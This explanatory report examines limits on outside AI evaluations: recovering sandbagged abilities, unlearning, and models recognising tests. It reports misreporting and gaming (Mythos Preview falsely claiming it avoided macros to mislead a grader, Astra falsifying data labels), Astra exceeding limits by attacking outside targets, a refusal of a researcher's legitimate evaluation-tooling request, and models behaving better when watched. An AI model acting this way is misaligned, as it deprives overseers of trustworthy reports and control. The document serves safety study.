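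The same assessment also offers some support for the opposing view, because deep access gave METR more evidence but METR still had to analyse it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what to make of it.

| Cap | What money and staff can do | What only the developer can do |
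|---|---|---|
| Tasks too short or too easy | Write longer tasks and pay people to attempt them | Share internal test results for comparison |
| Small token budget | Pay for more tokens, within the quota | Raise the quota |
| Simple agent software | Build a scaffold and tune it to the model | Supply its own scaffold and the interface features it relies on |
| Too few staff | Hire and train more | Give earlier notice, so that the same staff can do more |
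| Short testing period | Prepare the tests in advance | Provide the checkpoint sooner |
| No fine-tuning or internals on a closed-weight model | Nothing | Grant access |
| Unreleased models and training details | Nothing | Disclose them |

Once a model is public, evaluators with enough money can therefore overcome most of the limits on effort, at least for tests that work with the safeguards on. They can buy 50 million tokens per attempt and spend months testing. But by then the developer has already decided to release the model, and customers are using it.

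Before release, the developer sets the evaluators' quota and schedule. A higher quota and an earlier start would let evaluators find more without exposing the weights, so the usual security argument against deeper access doesn't apply. The developer would have to give up some computing capacity and either finish the checkpoint sooner or delay the launch.

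## How much fine-tuning and internal access reveal

Critics and defenders of API testing disagree first about how much higher a model would score if evaluators could fine-tune it or work with its internals. This shared gap is hard to measure in an ordinary model because nobody knows the best score it could reach. Researchers have therefore built models with a hidden ability of known size and tested which techniques recover it.

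### Planting a hidden ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that most later work uses. The researchers trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. Entering the password shows what the model can do. They then tried to get the same performance without it.

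They say that a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers to typical inputs for a task, and "possesses" the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary supplies the ability. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know the right prompt. By this definition, a model does not possess a capability that it could gain only through fine-tuning.

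A common measure of success is the share of the planted gap that a technique closes:

recovery = (score after the technique − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without it)

If a model scores 20% without the password and 70% with it, a technique that brings it to 60% has a recovery of 80%.

Greenblatt and colleagues mostly used models of about 7 billion parameters. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones, was less reliable. It recovered most of the ability to write code but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model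 so weak that few of its attempts were correct and could be rewarded.

The quality of the examples also mattered. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed far below its score with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. A model can therefore still score below its actual ability after fine-tuning.

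### Which techniques recover it

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several techniques for recovering models' hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, report that prompting and fine-tuning both recovered them in that study, although only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and that editing the model's activations failed.

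Le and colleagues overturned part of the last result. A model's activations differ consistently between when it hides an ability and when it answers honestly. Earlier attempts nudged the activations towards the honest pattern, but Le and colleagues overwrote the relevant part with its honest value. On eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On three models that Hofstätter's team had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It also worked on models specialised in code, but less reliably on a general one.

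They also found why nudging tends to fail. In one model, the score stayed low until the edit had moved the activations about three-fifths of the way to the honest value, and then it jumped. An edit that goes only halfway therefore gives the same low score as it would if there were nothing to find.

The method needs examples of the model answering honestly. For the eleven models, the researchers got these by entering the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Le and colleagues suggest that a few honest examples from another source would be enough. Fine-tuning needs only correct answers, which an evaluator can often write. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that edits like its own require access to the weights, and anyone with that access can already recover hidden abilities by fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability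 via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also treats supervised fine-tuning as a strong method for newer methods to match.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that adding random noise to the weights of a model that is hiding an ability can raise its score. Le and colleagues found that the technique failed on all eleven of their models.

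When evaluators try to recover a hidden ability, fine-tuning the model on their own data gives them most of the benefit that full access to its internals would. Charnock and colleagues class such fine-tuning as grey-box access, which they think developers could provide now.

Evaluators may not have correct answers if the model knows more than they do. Ryd and colleagues, in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, tested this on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. One team trained it to give plausible wrong answers. The other tried to recover its real ability with help from weaker models. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* gives the recovery rates:

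| Training | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Supervised, on answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85% to 94% |
| Supervised, on answers from a much weaker model | 40% on mathematics |
| Supervised and then reinforcement learning, even with the much weaker model | 88% to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost none on mathematics |

Reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the model to write wrong answers that the weaker model accepted. The best result also depended on the model being unable to distinguish training from real use. When it could, recovery on mathematics with the much weaker model fell from 88% to 36%.

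*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning failed to recover abilities in models built to resist it, while supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered them.

### Looking without knowing whether anything is hidden

The researchers in most of these experiments knew that the model was hiding something, which an evaluator usually doesn't know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by AISI in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which ones underperformed on purpose.

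Of the five models, Cedar imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks, and Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking tasks. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives, and the third was a small model padded to look like a larger one.

The searchers had access to the models' weights throughout. In the first phase, which allowed 160 person-hours, they could prompt the models, read transcripts and examine activations, but not train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They estimated a more than 90% chance that each harmless model was hiding something, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the rules of the exercise encouraged the searchers to exaggerate their confidence.

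Access to the internals might have helped. Probes that look for signs of deception in a model's activations gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but the double negatives had set off the same probes in other models, so the searchers didn't trust the readings. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a failure is absent, but as this case shows, evaluators also need a way to tell whether a probe is working.

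In the second phase, the searchers could train the models and had 80 more person-hours. They fine-tuned each model they had time for on one correct demonstration of a task. Cedar improved so much that they raised their probability that it was hiding something from 25% to 96%. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they had no time to train Oak on hacking tasks. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. Even evaluators with deep access can therefore miss an ability if they run out of time.

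Every time the researchers fine-tuned one of the two underperforming models on a correct demonstration of the task it was failing, it regained its full ability. Fine-tuning was less reliable for identifying these models, because harmless models sometimes improved too. For an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, recovering the ability matters more than knowing why the first score was low.

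Training the models not to refuse did not improve Cedar or Oak, because neither was refusing. Evaluators often get a helpful-only version of a model instead of fine-tuning access. This result suggests that such a version can stop refusing openly but still underperform in less obvious ways. The evidence comes from only two models built from the same original, so it can't show how often this would happen.

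### Knowledge that developers try to remove

A developer can create a similar gap without meaning to deceive anyone. "Unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, may only make that knowledge harder to reach.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, producing 65 versions. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%. It leaves out two methods that badly damaged the model's general abilities.

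| Version of the model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Gap between the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% | −4 points |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 38 points |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 33 points |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 32 points |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 25 points |
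| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 23 points |

Evaluators who could only write prompts would have found that six of these models knew little about hazardous biology. Their agreement would have been worthless as evidence of what someone who stole a model could learn from it, because the thief could restore most of the lost knowledge by fine-tuning. It would have been better evidence of what customers could learn, although customers might later find better prompts.

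The first row is at least as important, because it shows that tampering did no better than prompting when nobody had suppressed the model's knowledge. The size of the gap depends heavily on what was done to the model before the evaluator received it. If a developer gives an assurance that it has not suppressed the relevant capabilities, an evaluator can use that to judge which row is likely to apply. An evaluator without fine-tuning access can't check the assurance by tampering with the model.

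Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering with a model helps predict how well prompt attacks will work. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. AISI contributed another prompt attack, whose details it kept from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. So a score after fine-tuning is usually at least as high as what customers could get from a model with prompts, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. Adding tampering results to prompt results also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison. This is a reason to give evaluators deeper access even when they are only worried about attacks through the API. All of the unlearning results come from one small model.

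### A model with nothing planted

The best evidence about an ordinary model comes from OpenAI. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, the company fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to learn what an attacker could do with the weights (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

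The model improved substantially on many biology tests. On a set of open-ended questions about making biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, but after training it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and to using a web browser. An evaluator with a helpful-only version of the model and a search tool could get much of this improvement through an API, but would not get the training that made the model better at searching. Further training on biology also contributed.

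The result was different for hacking, where the trained model did slightly better on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, but within the margin of error. In longer simulated attacks, no version of gpt-oss succeeded without hints. OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among several attempts, but none added more than four points. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early.

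The value of a helpful-only version therefore varies greatly by subject. It matters most when a test asks openly for something dangerous. Most of OpenAI's biology tests ask about harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills as dangerous work, and the released model seldom refused them. OpenAI's older model o3 refused only 0.7% of hacking tasks, so the company used the ordinary version for comparison.

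OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk in either area, even after this training. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. But SecureBio took part in some of the biology tests, and OpenAI had better training methods than almost any attacker. Wallace and colleagues warn that their training sets were small and their agent software was basic, so a well-equipped attacker might still get more out of the model.

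OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, the method that failed in models built to resist it. If gpt-oss had been hiding an ability in biology, this training might not have revealed it. The risk is smaller for hacking, where OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning.

### Teaching a skill or revealing it

A model that scores higher after fine-tuning may have been hiding an ability, or it may have learned one during the training. AISI's exercise included games of tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always plays the same way. Most of the models, including harmless ones, won or drew nearly every game after training on a single winning game. They could repeat the moves they had seen, so the result doesn't show what they could do before training.

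Oak is a less obvious case. Its password raised its score on hacking tasks by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by 35, a recovery of about 270%. At most 13 of the 35 points came from the ability the password unlocks. The training either taught Oak the other 22 or drew out an ability that the password doesn't unlock. An evaluator without the password would see only the 35-point gain and could think Oak had been hiding nearly three times as much as it was.

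Whether fine-tuning taught the model an ability or revealed one it already had matters for some threats but not others. A thief with a copy of the weights can use both kinds of ability equally well. A customer who can only write prompts can't use a skill the model hasn't learned, so a score after fine-tuning may overstate the danger from customers. Only abilities the model already has are relevant to the worry that it is deliberately underperforming. Defenders of API testing can therefore reasonably reject some of the gain from fine-tuning as irrelevant to the risk they are discussing, but they need to know how much of it to reject.

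The experiments suggest several ways to find out:

- **Use poor examples.** A model can't learn good answers from bad ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from the same weak model they had learned to imitate, and performance rose slightly on two of four tasks. Some of that ability must already have been there.
- **Test other subjects.** Training a locked model on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had a different password. A lesson in one subject wouldn't normally teach the rest.
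- **Train a harmless model in the same way.** If it improves as much, the training is probably teaching. This check is imprecise. AISI's searchers saw a model they knew to be harmless gain 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks.
- **Edit the activations.** The edit that Le and colleagues used has the same fixed value for every question, so it can't supply the answers. A large gain from it is much better evidence of a hidden ability than a similar gain from fine-tuning.

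The last of these is the best argument for letting evaluators inspect a model's internals as well as fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is enough to find out how well a model can be made to perform, but inspecting the internals can help show whether the model had the ability before fine-tuning.

The unlearning experiments suggest that fine-tuning revealed knowledge the models still had. Brief training restored scores to between 57% and 71% in the versions listed above, close to the original 70% but hardly above it. If the models had been learning biology afresh, there would be no reason for their scores to stop near the original level.

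### What the gap is likely to be in practice

Planted abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones, because a password-locked model follows a simple rule and its makers have usually trained it to do the task well only recently. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this worry with tiny models that learned the password rule from the start of their training. Those models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples.

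There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Cedar's developers trained it to leave no trace in its answers, but a model that decided for itself to underperform might write its reasons in its chain of thought, where an evaluator with access could read them. Most natural gaps probably involve no deception. Greenblatt and colleagues mention models that gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated, a problem that better prompts would correct. They add that researchers know of only a few natural cases like this, so nobody can say which kind is typical.

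The table brings together the measurements by subject. A dash means that none of these experiments provides a figure.

| Subject | Hidden or suppressed ability | Nothing planted |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple-choice questions | Tampering beat prompting by 23 to 38 points after unlearning that left the model usable (Che and colleagues) | Tampering no better than prompting in Llama-3-8B (Che and colleagues) |
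| Biology, open-ended questions about threats | – | From 0% to above the expert baseline of about 20%, with refusals removed (Wallace and colleagues) |
| Hacking | Oak hid 13 points; one demonstration added 35 (Taylor and colleagues) | Gain within the margin of error (Wallace and colleagues) |
| Mathematics, science and programming | Best training recovered 88% to 99% (Ryd and colleagues, as reported by The Decoder) | – |

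On these figures, evaluators who all lack fine-tuning access seem to underestimate an ordinary model's abilities only slightly once its refusals are removed. But if something is suppressing the model's abilities, they can all underestimate them by enough to make a dangerous model look safe. Agreement among evaluators that a model is safe therefore deserves more trust when they also have good reason to think that nothing is suppressing its scores.

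The figures cover only part of what evaluators test. OpenAI left self-improvement out of the gpt-oss study because it judged the model far from a dangerous level and thought a little more training probably wouldn't change that. None of the experiments measures the gap on tasks that take a person days, where METR now has the most trouble. The experiments also measure only what a model can do, so they don't help an evaluator such as Apollo judge whether a model would choose to deceive its users.

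The models are also weaker than the ones evaluators now receive. After OpenAI's training, gpt-oss still did no better overall than o3, and it failed at hacking largely because it was a poor agent. Mythos Preview has since completed most of a long simulated attack in AISI's testing. A model like that might gain more from training in hacking, because it no longer fails for simpler reasons, or it might have little left to learn.

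Researchers could narrow this uncertainty by running the same tests on a current model in its released, helpful-only and fine-tuned forms. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tampering methods and scores both refusals and capability, which would make results easier to compare. With a closed-weight model, the developer would have to do the fine-tuning or provide a service for it. OpenAI has already done something similar for gpt-oss. It did the training itself and worked with SecureBio to test the result.

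## Models that recognise a test

Evaluators such as Apollo want to know how a model will behave when nobody is testing it, but recent models can often recognise a test. If a model behaves better when it does, every evaluator sees the better behaviour, because they all test the same model.

A simple formula shows why more evaluators can't average this error away:

observed rate of misbehaviour = w × A + (1 − w) × U

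Suppose a model recognises 95% of its test runs as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 2% of the others. An evaluator will observe misbehaviour in 0.1% of all runs. Ten evaluators with similar tests will measure that 0.1% more precisely, while the rate in real use may be 2%. If the model recognised every test run, they would see no misbehaviour.

Another evaluator can help if its tests lack the clues that let a model recognise the other evaluators' tests. But evaluators sometimes share tools as well as models. Anthropic has published Petri, a program in which one AI model audits another through simulated conversations, and AISI used an internal version of it to test GPT-6 Astra. If Petri's simulations have a recognisable style, a model could use it to recognise both organisations' tests.

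### Stated and unstated awareness

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes between stated and unstated awareness of being tested. Awareness is stated, or "verbalized", when the model's answer or reasoning mentions being in an evaluation. It is unstated when neither does but the model's activations suggest that it has recognised a test. An evaluator with access to the chain of thought can look for stated awareness, but needs access to the model's internals to find the unstated kind.

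Sandbagging is a separate problem from recognising a test. A model can recognise a capability test and still do its best, and the password-locked models described earlier underperform without recognising a test. The most worrying case is a model that gives weak answers because it has noticed a test.

OpenAI also tracks a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought as training continues. It uses the term oversight gaming for cases where a model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines a test.

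### Editing what o3 was thinking

Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, to test whether awareness of being in a test changes its behaviour. They measured how often o3 took covert actions, in which a model secretly does something it shouldn't. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

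A language model's next words depend on the text before them, including its own reasoning. To find out whether the thought "this is probably a test" affects what the model does, a researcher has to change that thought, keep everything else the same and let the model continue. Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't isn't enough, because a model might mention tests more often in far-fetched scenarios and misbehave less in those scenarios for some other reason. Standard API access doesn't let evaluators rewrite the reasoning, even when it lets them read it.

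The experiment shows that stated awareness made o3 behave better, although by an uncertain amount. Removing the reasoning changed the rate of covert actions by 11 points and inserting it changed the rate by about 6, perhaps because a sentence added by a researcher affects the model less than reasoning it generated itself. Even at a rate of 13.2%, any competent evaluator would have found that o3 takes covert actions, but would have underestimated how often.

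### Measurements inside Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic looked for unstated awareness in automated audits, where an AI auditor puts the model through invented situations. It first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing or monitoring. It then used a tool called an "activation verbalizer" to turn the model's activations just before each reply into a short description in ordinary language. Another model checked whether these descriptions mentioned an evaluation.

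In these conversations, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. Apollo Research splits the 7.6% into 0.8 percentage points stated and 6.5 unstated. The other 0.3 points may be turns with both signs, which Anthropic counts separately. An evaluator who relied on the chain of thought would have missed most of the awareness that Anthropic found.

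The share is larger for whole conversations, at about 29%, because a single instance of unstated awareness is enough for a conversation to count. Such awareness was especially common when the model faced shutdown, had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation or came across evidence of wrongdoing. Evaluators use similar scenarios to look for sabotage and deception, so the tests that matter most for loss of control may also be the easiest to recognise.

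Anthropic ran the same check on its staff's real use of Claude Code, its coding tool. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, showed unstated awareness, and none showed stated awareness. This suggests that the check doesn't flag awareness everywhere, although Anthropic warns that false readings could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic also tried to reduce the model's awareness and see whether it behaved worse. The method, called steering, has three steps:

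1. Give the model pairs of similar prompts, one in which an AI agent recognises a test and one in which it doesn't, and record the activations.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction that represents awareness of a test.
3. Push the activations away from that direction while the model works through the audit.

As a control, Anthropic repeated the last two steps with pairs of prompts unrelated to tests, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The comparison helps show whether any change comes from reducing awareness or just from interfering with the model.

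Steering an early version of Mythos Preview to suppress its awareness of being tested moderately increased misbehaviour. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports similar results, with one qualification. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the rate of misbehaviour stayed near zero under steering. Stated awareness of the test almost disappeared, but unstated awareness remained fairly high, so the test doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

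The rise in help with harmful requests is also hard to interpret. In one of the Mythos Preview audits, a user of a fictional darknet market tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and reasoned about nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described the exchange as a safety evaluation. Anthropic suggests in the Opus 4.6 card that suspecting a test may be part of how a model recognises misuse. If so, the model would have the same suspicion when a real criminal made the request, and suppressing that suspicion would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

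### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed for Anthropic's system card, preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment but a high level of stated awareness of being tested. Apollo believed it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. The summary says that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

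Awareness and lack of time both contributed to this decision. With longer access, Apollo might have built tests that the model didn't recognise.

AISI did report a result for the same model. It found no sabotage of safety research, and it found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On its own, this would suggest that awareness had become less of a problem. But AISI also showed the models pairs of conversations, one simulated and one from real use, and asked which was the test:

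| Model | Mentioned being evaluated | Picked the test from a pair (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three models at recognising a test and the least likely to mention it. AISI warned that this ability might make the model behave differently in its test scenarios than in real use. AISI found no sabotage and Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but Apollo explicitly asked that its report not be counted as reassurance. A reader who saw only the two findings could take both reports as reassuring.

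### Newer models

The problem has continued in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have significant rates of evaluation awareness, which they don't always state. It reports significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

At one high reasoning setting, Apollo found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate of awareness may be higher.

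OpenAI found that Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models. When OpenAI told it to think about anything except a history question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still gave the right answer. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence that it hasn't recognised one, though these results don't show that Astra hides its awareness.

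A fall in stated awareness of testing is hard to interpret, because the model may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned them less often. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found such statements in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The figure for Sol also needs checking, because OpenAI says that Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought for its later comparison with Astra.

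Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI adds that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could therefore still attack real ones by mistake.

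### More realistic tests and real use

Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one. Another model simulated the replies of the tools Astra used. A judge model then compared each new version with the original and mistook the new one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were impossible to tell apart.

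Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence that stated awareness doesn't explain Astra's improvement, though unstated awareness might explain some of it.

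Anthropic similarly reran 9,000 past requests that its own staff had made to Claude Code, this time using Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. If the requests are typical and Anthropic's checks are reliable, a sabotage rate above about one in 3,000 would probably have shown up. But ordinary coding requests seldom give a model much reason or opportunity for sabotage, so this is weak evidence about how it would behave in rare, high-stakes situations. Evaluators have to invent those situations, which makes them easier for a model to recognise as tests.

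Outside evaluators could run the same kind of test if developers gave them enough records of real use. They can also use AI models to write more convincing scenarios, though this doesn't always work. When an Anthropic researcher asked Opus 4.6 for software that would disguise test prompts as real ones, the model refused on the grounds that the request would undermine safety evaluations.

Anthropic's broader reply, as METR (2026) describes it in its review of the company's sabotage report, is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from an assessment that combines simulated scenarios, study of the model's internals, monitoring of real use and external testing. This argument is reasonable, because a model would have to get past several quite different methods. But it supports the developer's conclusion more than an outside evaluator's, since an evaluator with only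 API access can use just one or two of these methods. Anthropic also tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape detection in pre-release testing, but it had so much trouble eliciting the model's best performance that it has little confidence in the result.

Looking inside the model doesn't reliably show whether it recognises a test either. Anthropic built a second detector of test awareness for Mythos Preview, a probe based on pairs of prompts, and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. In AISI's sandbagging exercise, probes for deception gave false alarms. If every evaluator received the same faulty probe from a developer, they would share its mistakes too. If several evaluators built their own detectors, disagreement between the detectors would show that at least one was wrong.

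### Tests of what a model can do

Test awareness undermines capability tests less than tests of conduct. A model gains no knowledge of virology by recognising a difficult virology test, so a correct answer is still evidence that it has that knowledge. But if a model recognises a test of conduct, good behaviour shows only that it can behave well when it detects that it is being tested.

Recognising a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model also deliberately underperforms. Anthropic found little sign of this in Opus 4.6. It used another model to review 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities, and researchers checked the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also compared versions of the model from different stages of training, since a model that learned to sandbag might score worse in later versions. Scores dropped clearly on eight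 of about 200 tasks. Anthropic could explain six of the drops, for example by refusals that a helpful-only version didn't make. It suspects that harmless variation caused the other two, both on tasks about weapons of mass destruction.

Steering gave a similar result. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested on two sets of practical biology questions, the model's scores didn't change significantly. That is some evidence against sandbagging, although the blackmail test showed that steering can leave unstated awareness in place. Anthropic accepts that its checks could miss subtle, unstated sandbagging.

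GPT-5 sandbagged in tests by Apollo Research, which found that the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on request without being caught by monitors designed to detect sandbagging. Both sets of tests gave the model a reason or an instruction to deceive, so they don't show that either model sandbags in ordinary capability tests.

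Awareness of a grader can also raise a capability score if the model cheats. During training, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros (small programs that automate steps). The model used them anyway and added a line to its code claiming it hadn't. The verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written reasoning didn't mention a grader. An evaluator who reads the code can catch this kind of cheating without looking inside the model.

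Evaluators also have a better remedy for sandbagging than for good behaviour put on for a test. Fine-tuning on correct answers has recovered most planted abilities, so evaluators who can fine-tune a sandbagging model can often find out what it can do. But there are no correct answers to train on for how a model would behave unobserved, and if evaluators train it to behave differently, they are no longer testing the model the developer plans to release.

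## Whether evaluators with the same access agree, and whether later tests bear them out

Evaluators could agree for the wrong reasons because they share the same access limits or because the model recognizes that it is being tested. We can check past releases for this only where two evaluators asked nearly the same question about the same model, which is rare.

### How evaluators divide the work

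Nine outside organisations tested GPT-5. The Future of Life Institute lists what each of them covered, and sorting the list by subject shows how few evaluators worked on each one:

| Subject | Evaluators |
|---|---|
| Safeguards and jailbreaks | AISI, CAISI, Gray Swan, FAR.AI |
| Biology (AISI and CAISI also covered chemistry) | AISI, CAISI, SecureBio |
| Cyber attack | AISI, CAISI, Pattern Labs |
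| Automated AI research, self-replication and sabotage | METR |
| Covert and deceptive actions | Apollo |
| Content safety and psychological harm | Microsoft AI Red Team |

Only one of the nine reports on GPT-5 covered the risk that it might copy itself to other computers. AISI and CAISI covered the same three subjects, so their results would be the most useful to compare, but the Future of Life Institute lists what they tested without giving their results.

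The next table collects outside findings on four releases. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's system card and from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the hacking results for the two Claude models come from AISI and The Decoder.

| Model | Evaluator | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | Did it underperform on purpose in METR's tests? | Unlikely |
| | Apollo | Would it deceive or sandbag to protect a goal? | Sometimes |
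| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | Would it sabotage safety research? | No sabotage found |
| | AISI | How far would it get in a simulated network attack? | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| | Apollo | Is it misaligned? | No formal assessment |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | How far would it get in the same attack? | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| | METR | How long a software task could it finish? | At least 16 hours |
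| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Would it attack targets outside its task? | Yes, in 60 of 499 runs |
| | AISI | Would it sabotage safety research? | No sabotage found |
| | Apollo | Would it falsify research data? | Yes, in 17 of 10,000 runs |
| | SecureBio | How much virology does it know? | Highest score so far |
| | Irregular | Could it break into real software and hardware? | Yes, in 86 of 226 challenges |

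METR and Apollo seem to disagree about whether GPT-5 sandbags, but only Apollo's tests gave the model a reason to. Both results on Mythos Preview describe a very capable model, but one is about hacking and the other is about software work, so neither confirms the other.

AISI and Apollo came closer to asking the same question about Astra. AISI found no sabotage when Astra helped with safety research in a simulated AI company. In Apollo's test, Astra worked on simulated research into the welfare of AI models and falsified data labels 0.17% of the time. Sample size alone could explain the difference. At Apollo's rate, an evaluator would have a 43% chance of seeing no falsification in 500 runs, and would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of runs AISI made.

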